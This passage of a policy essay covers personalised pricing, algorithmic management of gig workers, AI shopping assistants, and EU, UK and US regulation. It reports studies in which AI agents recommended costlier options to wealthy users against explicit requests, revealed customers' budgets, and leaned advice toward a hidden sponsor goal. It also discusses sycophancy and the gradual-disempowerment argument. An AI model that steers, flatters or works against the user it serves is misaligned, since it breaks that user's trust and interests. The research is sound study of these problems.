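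Philosophers in Pettit's republican tradition object to a boss's unchecked power, whether or not software is involved. In *Private Government* (2017), Elizabeth Anderson compared many American workplaces to governments that do not answer to the people they govern. By this standard, software can worsen domination by making interference easy to carry out and hard to detect. But it can reduce domination if it applies a published rule that the employer cannot change alone. Uber's fixed commission had some of this effect, because the company could not charge a passenger more without paying the driver more.

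A liberal can reply that people may reasonably accept less control at work in return for other things they value, such as higher pay or the freedom to choose their hours. Uber told the BBC that thousands of drivers make a "positive choice" to use it. Using Uber's data, the economist M. Keith Chen and colleagues estimated in 2019 that drivers' gain from the work, meaning their earnings above the least they would accept, was more than twice what it would be under a less flexible arrangement. By setting pay individually for each driver, the platform could take that gain for itself.

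The liberal reply is persuasive when workers know the terms and could find other work, but weaker when the terms change after they have bought a car and arranged their lives around the job. One driver told the Oxford researchers that drivers had agreed to dynamic pricing "because we do not have any other option". A rule that lets workers keep their flexible hours but requires the platform to explain and negotiate changes to pay would answer much of the republican objection without overriding the workers' choice.

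### The law in December 2026

The European Union's Platform Work Directive, adopted in 2024, covers people who work through digital platforms. If the facts indicate that a platform directs and controls the work, the law presumes that the worker is an employee unless the platform proves otherwise (Thoughts of European, *Zero for 27*, 2026). Workers also gain the right to receive information about automated systems, to have a human review significant decisions, and to contest those decisions (The Brussels Times, *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive*, 2026).

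Member states had to write these rules into national law by 2 December 2026, but only four did so on time (Stawiska, 2026, *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law*). Italy, Slovakia and Estonia had adopted their laws by 1 December (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026, *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*). Lithuania appears to be the fourth, judging by *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (Haász, 2026). The other governments risk fines, and until they adopt their laws, workers in those countries generally cannot enforce the directive against a private platform. Simet and Bacciarelli put the number of platform workers in the EU at about 43 million, which was originally an official forecast for 2025.

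Subcontracting could weaken the directive, because a small subcontractor may be a courier's legal employer while the platform's app directs the work. In Germany, the Bundesrat, which represents the state governments, has called for food delivery platforms to employ their couriers directly. *Employees without Employers* (Bronowicka and Kocher, 2026) supports a ban on subcontracted labour in the industry.

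In the United States, California went furthest this year. Its governor signed Senate Bill 947 on 30 September, and the law takes effect on 1 July 2027. He had vetoed a similar bill in 2025, according to Crowell & Moring's *California SB 947 ("No Robo Bosses Act")* (2026).

| Question | EU directive | California SB 947 |
|---|---|---|
| Whom does it protect? | People working through platforms | Employees, with some exemptions |
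| Does it cover tasks and pay? | Platforms must explain their systems and review important decisions | It has no specific rules on either |
| Who decides on dismissal? | A human must decide to suspend or close an account | A human must corroborate a decision based mainly on software |
| Can workers compare notes? | Platforms must let workers contact one another privately | It requires no such channel |

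California's law bars employers from relying solely on an automated system to fire someone, but they may rely on it primarily if a human checks the decision against other information, according to the text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026). ABC News' *California Gov. Gavin Newsom signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026) overstates this as a ban on relying on AI to decide to fire someone. Employers that rely primarily on a system must notify the employee in writing and, on request, describe the data used. The penalty is $500 per violation. Automation bias could make the human check a formality, so an evaluator should ask how often reviewers overturn the software's decisions.

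Gig workers may fall outside the law. In the drafts compiled in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026), legislators replaced "worker" with "employee" and removed most references to "deactivation", the platforms' term for closing someone's account. Courts may have to decide whether gig workers are covered, because the law defines an employer broadly enough to include anyone who controls a person's wages or hours.

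Colorado's House Bill 26-1210 would have stopped companies from using surveillance data to set an individual worker's wages, but the governor vetoed it in June, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Labor and Employment Summary of Major Legislation* (2026). The bill would still have allowed individual wages based on seniority or performance if employers disclosed the data they used (Labor and Employment Law Insights, 2026).

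Individually set pay therefore remains legal in most of the United States as long as it respects minimum wage and discrimination laws. Making drivers employees would not end it. Equitable Growth's *Algorithmic wage discrimination requires policy solutions that enforce predictability* points out that, as employees, drivers would gain a wage floor, overtime pay and the right to form a union, but platforms could still vary pay above the minimum to influence when and where drivers work.

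Unions can sometimes obtain information that the law does not clearly guarantee. Fordham Law News describes a dispute at IBM in Japan, where unionised staff complained in 2020 that the company would not explain how it used AI to help evaluate them and set their pay rises. After an investigation by a labour relations commission, IBM agreed to tell the union the 40 categories of data it used.

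## Individual prices and offers, and the loss of comparison

IBM's staff in Japan had a union to demand an explanation for them. Customers rarely have a group to do this, and usually discover a price is unfair by finding out what somebody else paid.

Individual prices and offers add to atomisation because they make it harder for customers to compare what they get and complain together. Suppose Helen and her neighbour are both offered the same broadband contract for £33 a month. If the provider raises the price, they both notice and have the same complaint. Under personalised pricing, the provider uses data about each buyer to set that buyer's price. Helen then can't tell whether her £38 is high, and a neighbour who pays £31 has little reason to support her complaint. Leaving also does less for other customers, because a provider with one price may have to cut it for everybody when careful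 shoppers leave, while a provider with individual prices can cut it for those shoppers alone. Even when prices are identical, customers who each see a different ranking or answer don't know which options the others saw.

### Who gains from individual prices

Suppose three buyers value a good at 10, 7 and 4, and each unit costs 2 to supply. If the seller must charge everyone the same price, a price of 10 earns a profit of 8, a price of 7 earns 10, and a price of 4 earns 6. The seller therefore charges 7, and the third buyer goes without. The table compares this outcome with what happens under individual prices, and when a rival charges everyone 6. In the table, buyers stay with the first seller when prices are equal.

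| Situation | Prices paid | Profit | Buyers keep | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One price, no rival | 7, 7, none | 10 | 3 | 13 |
| Individual prices, no rival | 10, 7, 4 | 15 | 0 | 15 |
| One price, with a rival | 6, 6, none | 8 | 5 | 13 |
| Individual prices, with a rival, everyone compares | 6, 6, 4 | 10 | 5 | 15 |
| Individual prices, with a rival, second buyer doesn't compare | 6, 7, 4 | 11 | 4 | 15 |

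If the seller has no rival, individual prices raise the total gain from 13 to 15 because all three people buy, but the seller takes all of it. Individual prices do not leave buyers worse off when there is a rival and everyone compares offers. If several sellers with the same costs competed for each buyer, prices would fall towards 2 and buyers would keep almost all of the 15.

The last row shows why comparison matters. A seller with a single price would not charge 7, because the first buyer would leave and the seller's profit would fall from 8 to 5. The first buyer's willingness to shop around therefore also protects the second. Individual prices remove that protection, and a seller may be able to use personal data to predict which buyers are unlikely to compare.

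In practice, sellers can only estimate the most each buyer would pay, so buyers usually keep some of the gain from a purchase. Jean-Pierre Dubé and Sanjog Misra (2023) estimated the effects of personalised pricing using pricing experiments at the recruitment site ZipRecruiter, whose customers are businesses. Compared with the most profitable single price, personalised prices would raise profit by 19% and reduce customers' total gain by 23%, although more than 60% of customers would pay less.

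### What sellers are known to do

In January 2025, staff at the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) published *Surveillance Pricing 6(b) Study*, based on documents from six firms that sell pricing tools or advice, including Mastercard and McKinsey. Together the firms had at least 250 clients. Some tools set prices for a whole group of shops, while others could use a person's location, browsing or mouse movements to choose a discount or reorder search results. Several firms claimed that their tools increased clients' revenue by 2–5%.

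In the FTC's press release, then-chair Lina Khan said that retailers "frequently" used personal information to set targeted prices. The staff findings are weaker evidence than her statement suggests. Their examples are hypothetical, such as a new parent who sees the more expensive baby thermometers first, and some of the firms denied that their tools set individual prices. Ferguson (2025), in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, complained that the majority had rushed out the findings before a change of president.

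Shoppers produced clearer evidence by comparing prices with one another. For Groundwork Collaborative's *Same Cart Different Price* (2025), 437 people filled identical baskets on the grocery delivery service Instacart at the same time, most of them during video calls. The researchers could use 193 of their submissions. About 74% of the items had more than one price, and their highest price was on average 13% above the lowest. A dozen eggs from one shop cost from $3.99 to $4.79. Sometimes everyone saw the same sale price but different "original" prices, which made the discount look bigger to some people.

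Age, income, race and gender did not explain the price differences, although a sample this small could miss modest effects. Instacart said it had assigned prices at random, so the tests probably found price experiments rather than personalised pricing. The researchers estimated that the differences could cost a household $1,200 a year, but a household would lose that much only if it always got the highest prices and would otherwise have got the lowest.

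Random prices still stop people from knowing what others pay, and no shopper could have discovered the experiments alone. Instacart backed down quickly once people had compared prices. Fortune's *Instacart ends a program that tested how much shoppers would pay* (2025) reports that the company stopped all such tests that December.

Other sellers may limit price differences for fear that customers will compare prices. *Personalised Pricing* (2025) cites an experiment in which sellers avoided offering very low prices to the customers who valued a product least, so as not to antagonise those who valued it most. That restraint would weaken if customers could not see one another's prices.

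Public evidence of personalised pricing remains limited, as Smalley (2026) notes in *NYC to bar surveillance pricing as momentum for bans grows nationwide*. More may come soon, because in October 2026 the FTC ordered nine companies, including Delta, Uber, Instacart and Walmart, to explain how they set prices and, in some cases, gig workers' pay. The companies have 45 days to answer, and the orders are part of a study, not an accusation, according to James (2026) in *Full list of companies FTC probing over "personalized pricing"*.

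### Offers inside assistants

Companies have begun putting individual offers into AI products. In *New tech and tools for retailers to succeed*, Srinivasan (2026) announced a Google trial called Direct Offers. Retailers set up discounts, and Google's AI decides when to show them to people shopping in AI Mode, its conversational search. If a rug costs $100 and only some shoppers see a 20% discount, the others pay $20 more without knowing it.

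Critics, including Senator Elizabeth Warren, objected to Google's wider shopping plans, which mention personalised "upsells". Search Engine Journal's *Google: AI Mode Checkout Can't Raise Prices* reports Google's reply that upselling means showing premium options, not charging more for the same product. But an assistant can still lead people to spend more by showing them premium options.

*Et Tu, Brute?* (Priyanshu, Vijay et al., 2026) tested 13 models with 32 invented users. The users made identical requests for flights, health insurance or doctoral programmes, and the agents chose from the same 200 options at the same prices. When the agents could read a user's profile or emails, eight of the models systematically recommended more expensive options to wealthier users without being told to. The price gap was largest with Claude Opus 4.8, at $198 for flights and $284 a month for insurance.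 In one case, a user asked for the most affordable flight. The agent read three emails about the user's finances, then recommended a $601 business-class seat, although a $91 ticket was available.

A price gap between the agents' recommendations to rich and poor users is not always harmful, since some wealthy people want better seats, but it clearly works against wealthy users who have asked for the cheapest option. Blocking the agents' access to financial information nearly removed the gap, but blocking information about employment increased GPT-5.5's gap for insurance from $122 to $171 a month. Fares were the same for everyone, so users could discover the gap only by comparing recommendations.

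An agent can also reveal how much its user would pay. In Alavi and Nozari's *When Agents Shop for You* (2026), agents shopped for headphones for invented customers with spending limits from $50 to $500. Some agents received only a description of the customer, such as a consultant who travels often, and others received a confidential budget. A second model read each conversation and estimated the customer's limit. When agents had only a description, the estimate rose by $1.00 for each extra dollar in the true limit, compared with $0.21 when they had a confidential budget. Removing personal details from the transcripts did little to hide the limit, because the agent's questions and hesitations still reflected the customer's means.

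The researchers wrote each description to suggest a particular limit, so the second model may only have recognised a stereotype. It might do much worse with someone who doesn't fit it, such as a thrifty consultant. A seller could still use such guesses to set prices, and would then quote the thrifty consultant a price meant for someone who spends freely.

### Disclosure laws and bans

New York's Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Act took effect on 10 November 2025 after a free-speech challenge failed, according to Skadden's *New York Algorithmic Pricing Law Enacted* (2026). Companies that use an algorithm and personal data to set a price must display the words "THIS PRICE WAS SET BY AN ALGORITHM USING YOUR PERSONAL DATA". Insurance Journal's *New York Law Requiring Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Goes Into Effect* (2025) lists exemptions for insurers, other regulated financial firms and some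 transport and delivery services that use location to price trips.

Researchers do not appear to have measured the notice's effect on prices or purchases. Groundwork Collaborative points out that companies do not have to reveal which data they used or whether the data raised the price. Helen would learn that her £38 price was personalised but not that her neighbour pays £31. Researchers could test the notice by showing it to randomly chosen shoppers and recording how many look for a better price elsewhere.

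The FTC's draft policy of August 2026 would go further by requiring businesses to explain the basis for personalising a price, and the types of data used, when people reasonably expect the price not to depend on their data. Merely calling a price "exclusive" would probably be misleading, according to *New York City's surveillance pricing ban bill* (2026). The Future of Privacy Forum, a non-profit, replied that many retailers personalise prices to offer discounts, and asked how regulators would decide which price is the normal one.

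New Jersey, Connecticut, Maryland and Seattle have passed bans instead, and New York City's council approved one on 12 November by 44 votes to 5. The city's bill allows loyalty schemes and discounts for groups such as veterans. It covers only prices based on personal data, so random experiments like Instacart's would apparently remain legal.

### The same advice with different offers

Assistants also seem to make people's ideas more alike. Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser (2024) had about 300 people write very short stories and gave some of them ideas from GPT-4. Readers rated the stories with AI ideas as better, especially those by less creative writers, but these stories were more similar to one another. When Lennart Meincke and colleagues (2025) analysed ideas for a toy made from a brick and a fan, 94% of those from people using ChatGPT overlapped with someone else's, and nine people chose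 the same name, "Build-a-Breeze Castle".

The convergence can favour one culture. Dhruv Agarwal and colleagues (2025) found that AI writing suggestions made Indian participants write more like Americans. The convergence can also depend on how developers train a model. Vishakh Padmakumar and He He (2024) found that essays became less varied when people wrote with InstructGPT, which OpenAI had trained on human feedback, but not when they wrote with the earlier GPT-3.

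These were short tasks, usually with one model, so they do not show that a whole society's ideas are narrowing. Some convergence is useful. At Procter & Gamble, AI helped technical and commercial staff produce more balanced proposals. Most savers would benefit from the same advice to diversify.

An assistant can give users similar advice but different offers, because its replies depend both on a model that millions of people share and on information about each user. Helen and her neighbour might read almost the same argument for a two-year contract and then see different prices. In the flight experiment, for example, one model's general tendency to match recommendations to wealth produced different results for each user.

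Similar advice can also make comparison less informative. Suppose 11 friends each have a 70% chance of being right about whether a contract is fair. If they judge independently, the majority will be right about 92% of the time. If they all repeat the same answer from a model that is also right 70% of the time, their shared view is no more likely to be right than a single answer, though they may still take their agreement as strong confirmation.

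### Losing influence without anyone deciding to take it

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that institutions serve people partly because they need them. Firms need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. In this view, if AI takes over more of these roles, institutions have less reason to respond to people, even if people keep their formal rights.

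This can happen without anyone planning it, because a firm that refuses to replace staff with AI may lose to competitors, and a government that refuses may fall behind other countries. Losses in one area can then cause losses in another, for instance if firms that no longer depend on workers use their wealth to change the law. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that, even without a sudden advance in AI or a hostile AI system, the process could end in an existential catastrophe in which people cannot regain control over their future.

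Personalised pricing resembles a small part of this. A retailer that buys a pricing tool to raise revenue by a few per cent may weaken its customers' collective influence without intending to. But its customers can still refuse to buy, so their loss is far smaller than the one Kulveit and colleagues fear.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume AI keeps progressing without interruption while people gradually lose influence. People may also resist long before the process ends. Instacart stopped its tests within weeks, and several legislatures have banned personalised pricing while there is still little evidence of it. A defender of the argument can reply that these companies and politicians still needed customers and voters.

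The claim that people have influence only while institutions need their work is also doubtful. Pensioners are a powerful voting group in many countries. States funded by oil instead of taxes are often less answerable to their citizens, which supports the claim, but Norway remained a democracy after it found oil. Strong institutions that exist before the change may therefore make a large difference.

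Loyal AI assistants might help people notice a loss of influence and organise against it. But loyalty to each user would not be enough if every assistant helped its own user get ahead of the others, because competition drives that loss.

The argument is hard to test as a whole because no single event would confirm it. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) takes one version, in which AI displaces workers until many people cannot afford basic necessities, and breaks it into steps that researchers can check separately. For example, that version would become less plausible if wages kept their share of national income while AI took over more tasks.

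## Choosing protections and checking that they work

Few protections help with more than one problem. For example, a "Sponsored" label identifies advertising but does not help a student who has stopped practising algebra. The table matches the main problems to possible protections.

| Problem | Protection | State of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Lost practice | Hints before answers | Avoided the loss in one school trial |
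| Handed-over value judgements | Questions that return the decision to the user | Apparently untested |
| Flattery | Training against it | Can change replies; lasting benefit to users unknown |
| Hidden sponsorship | Labels | Little effect in the bookshop experiment |
| Hidden sponsorship | Bans on commissions | Reduced biased sales of investments, with side effects |
| Unwanted purchases by an agent | Confirmation before payment | Untested; may weaken as requests multiply |
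| Difficulty leaving an operator | Easier switching | Few bank customers moved when switching became easy |
| Loss of comparison | Pooled data and group bargaining | Exposed price tests; helped energy customers to switch |

### Changing how the assistant replies

Having an assistant give hints before answers is the protection with the best evidence. Hints prevented the loss of learning in the Turkish school experiment, but that version of the chatbot had correct solutions and teachers' advice on common mistakes. A general-purpose assistant would not have these, so its hints might be worse.

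Hints suit questions that have a correct answer, but when a question depends on what the user values, an assistant can leave the decision to the user. Suppose Helen asks whether to take a better-paid job that would keep her away from home four nights a week. The assistant could set out the pay and the travel and ask what she would miss most, rather than telling her to accept.

Researchers do not appear to have tested whether such questions help people make choices that fit their values better. The closest result is discouraging, because the UK AI Security Institute found that telling a model to be more careful did not reliably change how many people followed its advice. To test the questions directly, researchers could ask people to rank what matters to them, then randomly assign each person an assistant that gives a verdict or one that asks questions. Months later, they would compare each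 person's decision with their ranking. An assistant can also steer people through its choice of questions. And questions are sometimes the wrong response, because someone who asks whether it is normal for a partner to hit them needs a clear answer.

Developers can train models to flatter less, but a cooler tone would not be enough. Cheng and colleagues' experiments showed that the effect of flattery depends on whether the assistant approves of what the user did. An evaluator could check for undue approval by presenting the same facts about a quarrel in two conversations, once from each person's side. If the assistant tells each person that they are in the right, it has flattered at least one of them. But developers that also train on user ratings may undo this work, since people tend to prefer flattery.

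Some companies try to protect advice by separating the commercial goal from the model that answers, as OpenAI does with its ads. Separation helps only if nothing influenced by that goal reaches the answer. Li (2026), in *Same Dangerous Objective, Opposite Advice*, found in 25 invented cases that one OpenAI model's advice could still lean towards a hidden goal the model had never seen. An auditor should therefore compare the whole system's advice with and without a sponsor, because inspecting only the last model's instructions could miss the influence. The test had no human participants, so it does not show that anyone would have followed the advice.

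### The cost of friction and the charge of paternalism

Every hint, question or confirmation takes time. A confirmation is worth asking for when

p × r × L > c

where p is the chance that the agent's proposal is a mistake, r is the chance that the user catches it, L is the loss if they don't, and c is the cost of the user's time. Suppose p is 5% and r is 50%. For a broadband contract where a mistake costs Helen £60, the check saves her £1.50 on average. If it takes three minutes and she values her time at £12 an hour, it costs her 60p, so it is worthwhile. For a grocery substitution where a mistake costs £1, the check saves 2.5p, and even half a minute costs 10p.

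Too many approval requests could make them less effective. People who approve forty trivial purchases a week may stop reading the requests, which lowers r for the important ones. Requiring the agent to ask only above a set price would avoid much of this.

Giving hints instead of answers takes up users' time, but the more serious objection is that it is paternalistic. It imposes someone else's idea of self-improvement on an adult who wants an answer. As Beauchamp and Childress argued about patients, autonomy also includes the right to leave a decision to others.

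The best reply to the objection is to let users decide in advance how the assistant should help them. Helen could ask for hints when she studies Spanish and for answers when she deals with her broadband, much as Danaher chose to block his own distracting apps. The assistant would then follow her decision. Someone still has to set a default for people who never choose, and no default is neutral, but making it easy to change answers most of the objection. The objection also has little force against rules that bind only the operator, such as a ban on invented deadlines, because they take no decision away from Helen.

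### What developers promise

Developers also publish their own rules. OpenAI revised its rules, called the Model Spec, on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that the company wants models to use good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover. The document is now organised around five values, including human agency. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises human agency as strengthening people's ability to "understand, choose and act for themselves", and reports that OpenAI added default behaviours to support it.

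A default may protect users better from the model's own habits than from an operator. OpenAI's *sharing the latest model spec*, which introduced the February 2025 version, listed "avoiding steering users with an agenda" among its principles, but noted that operators and users could override most of the guidelines. OpenAI's *our approach to the model spec* argues that if the company trained models to follow only the instructions it thought good for society, it would be judging morality for everyone. Following instructions respects the autonomy of whoever gives them. But when an operator wants to sell a customer a contract that she would be better off without, respecting the operator's wishes does not ensure that the model respects hers.

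Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, deals with this conflict more directly. It lets operators restrict and adjust what Claude does but not turn it against the users it is serving, for example by having it pressure them with false urgency or threats. Under the constitution, Claude should also respect people's right to make decisions about their own lives. The constitution treats reliance as acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection, a test that is close to Frankfurt's standard and has the same weakness.

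A developer's written rules are weak evidence of how its AI models behave. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026), a Chinese news report based on Reuters, OpenAI acknowledges that its current models do not yet fully reflect its new Model Spec.

An outsider could test compliance as follows:

1. Choose one rule and write pairs of cases that differ only in what the rule covers, such as the same broadband question with and without an instruction to favour a sponsor.
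2. Decide beforehand which replies would break the rule.
3. Run each case many times, in the public product as well as through the developer's interface, because the two may behave differently.
4. Have people judge the replies without knowing which version produced them.
5. Publish the results with the date and the model's name, and repeat the test after each update.

The test cases need to be difficult, because a test built from examples with obvious answers would be too easy to pass. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, complains that many of the Spec's new examples have obvious answers and so give little guidance on hard cases.

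The test would also have to be large. If an evaluator finds no violations in n independent conversations, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at the usual 95% confidence level. After 300 conversations without a violation, the rate could therefore still be about 1%. An evaluator would need about 3,900 conversations without a violation to rule out a rate of 1 in 1,300, the rate at which Sharma and colleagues found severe distortions of belief.

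Outsiders cannot verify some promises from a model's replies alone. OpenAI points out that the Spec includes commitments about its training intentions and how it deploys models. Outsiders would need access to the company's records to check these.

### The European Union's ban on manipulation

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has banned certain manipulative systems since February 2025, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Suppose Helen lives in Dublin, and her assistant invents a deadline and leaves out a contract that would have cost her €60 less over two years. The ban applies only if her case meets every condition in the table.

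| Condition | Helen's case |
|---|---|
| The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques | The invented deadline is deceptive; the omission alone would be arguable |
| Their aim or effect is to distort behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing an informed decision | Probably met, since she did not know the facts that mattered |
| She takes a decision that she would not otherwise have taken | Met if she would have chosen the cheaper contract |
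| This causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm | Probably not met by a loss of €60 |

The law usefully covers effect as well as aim, as the table shows, so a regulator need not prove that anyone meant to distort Helen's behaviour. The third condition is hard to prove for one customer, but a randomised audit could show that the assistant changed many customers' choices.

The last condition is the main obstacle. An assistant could redirect customers as often as the bookshop's did and still escape the ban if each customer lost little. A regulator might argue that a loss of €60 each for a million customers is significant harm to a group. The Act refers to groups, and one recital mentions harm that accumulates over time, but neither settles whether small losses to many people together count as significant harm. A separate ban on exploiting people's age, disability or social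 or economic situation also requires significant harm. That ban would fit an assistant that pushed payday loans on people in serious debt much better than it fits Helen's case.

This high threshold is defensible because the Act bans these systems outright, and a lower one might catch ordinary advertising, which, according to the same recital, should not in itself count as harmful manipulation. Smaller losses would then be left to consumer law.

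### Consumer law and the Digital Fairness Act

The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 does not require significant harm. A misleading practice is unfair if it is likely to lead an average consumer to make a purchasing decision they would not otherwise have made. The invented deadline would almost certainly meet this test. The directive also bans search results that hide payment for a higher ranking, though it is less clear that a conversational recommendation counts as a search result. Helen therefore has a better claim against ordinary steering under this older law.

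On 11 November 2026, the European Commission proposed replacing the directive with a regulation that would apply directly in all 27 member states. The *Digital Fairness Act* (European Commission, 2026) would keep the directive's substance and add rules for newer practices. It is not yet law. Parliament and the member states' governments have yet to take positions, and the rules would apply 12 months after entry into force (EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, *The Digital Fairness Act*, 2026). Under one timetable cited alongside *Digitalregeln* (Busch, Eßmeyer and colleagues, 2026), it would be fully binding by 2030 at the latest.

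The proposal has specific rules for software that makes contracts on a consumer's behalf. On first use, the consumer would have to choose whether to confirm every contract, only those that meet criteria such as a maximum price, or none. Dolejš adds in *Evropská komise předložila návrh Digital Fairness Act* that consumers could change this setting at any time, and that the rules would cover the software even if the consumer approves every purchase. The earlier calculation favours the second option, with a price limit as the criterion.

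If the agent's provider receives money for proposing a contract, or has a conflict of interest with the seller, the agent would have to disclose this and get the consumer's confirmation, whatever the user's setting. Legal 500's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026), an analysis by the law firm William Fry, describes this as a duty of loyalty in the form of a product specification. An agent funded by subscriptions could act alone, while one funded by commissions would have to ask each time. Christoph Busch, a law professor whose work the Commission drew on, has said that the disclosure duty should keep agents from becoming "double agents".

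The rule gives companies a commercial reason to refuse commissions, which may matter more than the disclosure itself. But it has gaps. If every provider on Helen's shortlist pays the operator, any contract she confirms will involve a conflict of interest, and she will not learn from the notice about the provider that refused to pay. The article also excludes financial services, where a biased recommendation can be very expensive. And it apparently does not cover assistants that only advise, because it applies to software that can make contracts.

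A more general article would prohibit online interfaces that are likely to deceive or manipulate consumers, again without requiring significant harm. It could cover an assistant that gives advice, if regulators accept that a conversation is part of an interface. The ban on harmful personalised pricing is much narrower. It would apply only when the seller knows with reasonable certainty that the buyer is a minor or vulnerable, so it would not affect Helen's £38 price. Sellers would not have to collect more data to find out whether a buyer is protected.

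Commentators disagree about whether the proposal does enough. Busch calls it the largest reform of consumer law in 20 years and thinks it closes gaps left by the AI Act. Domínguez de Olazábal, who advises the campaign group European Digital Rights, argues in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (2026) that it still leaves too much of the work to users. In *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (2026), Sibony, Esposito and colleagues consider it an open question whether consumers would be well protected from AI agents and personalised prices. The Commission estimates that the measures could prevent €13.7 billion a year in consumer losses, but this figure covers the whole proposal and is little help in judging the rules' effect on agents. The weak results for labels support Domínguez de Olazábal's concern wherever the rules rely on people reading a notice.

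### Britain, and companion chatbots in the United States

In Britain, where Helen lives, the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, tested the law of England and Wales against scenarios involving assistants. It concluded that the law provides "insufficient protection" against the likely harms, according to *Advanced AI Assistants*, a summary by the law firm Wiggin. Data protection, consumer, contract and human rights law each cover part of the problem, but lawmakers did not design them for assistants, and how they apply is often uncertain. These are lawyers' readings of imagined cases, so a court might rule more or less favourably to users.

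The 2026 guidance from the Competition and Markets Authority, which enforces consumer law, tells businesses that they are responsible for what their AI agents do, just as they are for what their employees do, even if another company supplied the agent. A broadband provider is therefore responsible if its agent invents a deadline. The Authority can fine firms up to 10% of their worldwide turnover for breaking consumer law. The guidance only explains existing duties, so it does not help where the Institute found that no duty exists.

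US states have concentrated on companion chatbots. New York's law, in force since November 2025, requires companion services to respond to signs of suicidal thoughts and to remind users regularly that they are not talking to a person. California's Senate Bill 243, in force since January 2026, has similar rules on suicide, requires disclosure where a user might mistake the chatbot for a human, and adds protections for children, including a reminder at least every three hours to take a break. It also lets people sue if a violation injures them. The proposed EU KIDS Act would subject AI chatbots to age restrictions and safety-by-design duties, according to Morrison Foerster's *European Digital Compliance* (2026).

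The crisis rules may save lives, but there is little reason to expect the reminders to reduce dependence. Most people who grow attached to a companion presumably know it is an AI, and labelling a chatbot as AI did not make it less persuasive in the experiment described earlier. The two state laws do not specifically prohibit making users feel guilty for saying goodbye, although companion apps commonly do this. Testers can easily detect such replies, so a ban on them would be simpler to check than a reminder's effect on loneliness.

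### Loyalty and commissions

A general duty of loyalty would go further than rules for particular tactics because it would also cover methods that no legislator has thought of, including the flat descriptions in the bookshop. The legal scholar Jack Balkin has argued that companies holding sensitive data about people should owe them duties like those of a doctor or lawyer. For an assistant, this would mean putting the user's interests first whenever they conflict with the operator's.

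Lina Khan and David Pozen objected in 2019 that a company's directors also owe duties to its shareholders, and that a firm that depends on advertising revenue cannot easily be loyal to the people it shows ads to. If so, the duty might give users a false sense of security. A defender can reply that the law already requires some professionals to put their clients first, even though they make money from them. It is also unclear what loyalty requires when Helen wants something she will probably regret. A court could avoid that question by applying a narrower duty that bars the operator from profiting from advice when it hides its interest in that advice.

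Banning commissions removes one conflict of interest, and Britain has tried it in another industry. It banned commissions on most retail investment advice at the end of 2012. Two years later, a review for the financial regulator found that sales had fallen for products that had paid advisers high commissions, which suggests that commissions had biased advice. But another official review in 2016 found that many people with modest savings could not get affordable advice.

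A ban on commissions for assistants could make free services harder to fund. Banning only undisclosed commissions would be milder, but disclosure can backfire. In experiments that Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore published in 2005, people guessed the value of a jar of coins with help from advisers who earned more when the guesses were high. Advisers who had to disclose this incentive exaggerated more, and the guessers did not discount the advice enough to compensate. An assistant may not react to disclosure as those advisers did, but the company that writes its instructions could.

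### Switching, and agents that users control

Pettit's standard gives a reason to make leaving easy, since an operator has less power over people who can leave. EU and UK data protection law entitles people to a portable copy of data they have provided. It is less certain that this right covers everything an assistant has inferred about them, and those inferences may be what makes the assistant useful.

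Experience in banking suggests that portability may have only a modest effect on switching. British banks have guaranteed since 2013 to move a customer's current account within seven working days, but in 2016 the competition authority found that only about 3% of customers switched each year. People don't leave if they can't tell that they are getting a poor deal. Portability also creates a risk, because a file containing years of someone's confidences would be valuable to a thief or an unscrupulous new operator.

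Users could instead use their own agent at every shop. In August 2026, a US appeals court lifted a preliminary injunction that Amazon had won against a shopping agent made by Perplexity. The court held, on the evidence so far, that under a federal computer crime law, the user who directs the agent is the one accessing Amazon's systems. The ruling makes it harder for platforms to use that law to block independent agents, though they may have other legal or technical means.

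*Paper Calls for Digital Fairness Act to Regulate Agentic AI* describes an earlier proposal from Busch to require sellers to provide standard software connections for buying, cancelling and withdrawing, with consent steps built in. An agent using these connections would not have to read pages that a seller designed to influence it. Sellers can fairly object to the expense and the risk of fraud. Equality is also a concern, because if better agents get better prices, as in Anthropic's experiment with its employees, people who can afford only a weak agent may lose out without noticing.

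### Pooling data

None of these protections shows Helen what anyone else was offered, and an assistant that is perfectly loyal to her would not necessarily tell her. A consumer group, union or data cooperative could collect receipts, offers and conversations from many people, compare them, and negotiate or complain for everyone. Groundwork Collaborative's shoppers and Worker Info Exchange's drivers have already shown that pooled records can reveal what no individual could see. (The EU's platform work rules support this by giving workers a channel to contact one another.)

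Neighbours comparing prices cannot tell on their own whether one company's assistant gets worse deals than another's. Suppose one assistant's users pay £1 a month more on average than a rival's, while individual prices vary with a standard deviation of £5. A comparison between two people would mostly reflect chance. To estimate the average difference to within 50p either way, at 95% confidence, a group would need about 770 customers of each assistant. It would also need to check that the two sets of customers were buying similar contracts.

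Acting as a group can also get results. In 2018, the British energy regulator, Ofgem, ran a randomised trial with about 50,000 households that had been on their supplier's default tariffs for years. A comparison service negotiated a cheaper tariff for them as a group and helped them switch. About 22% of the households that received the offer switched, compared with under 3% of those that did not receive it. The trial does not show how much the group tariff, the letters and the practical help each contributed, but a regulator mainly needs to know whether the combination works.

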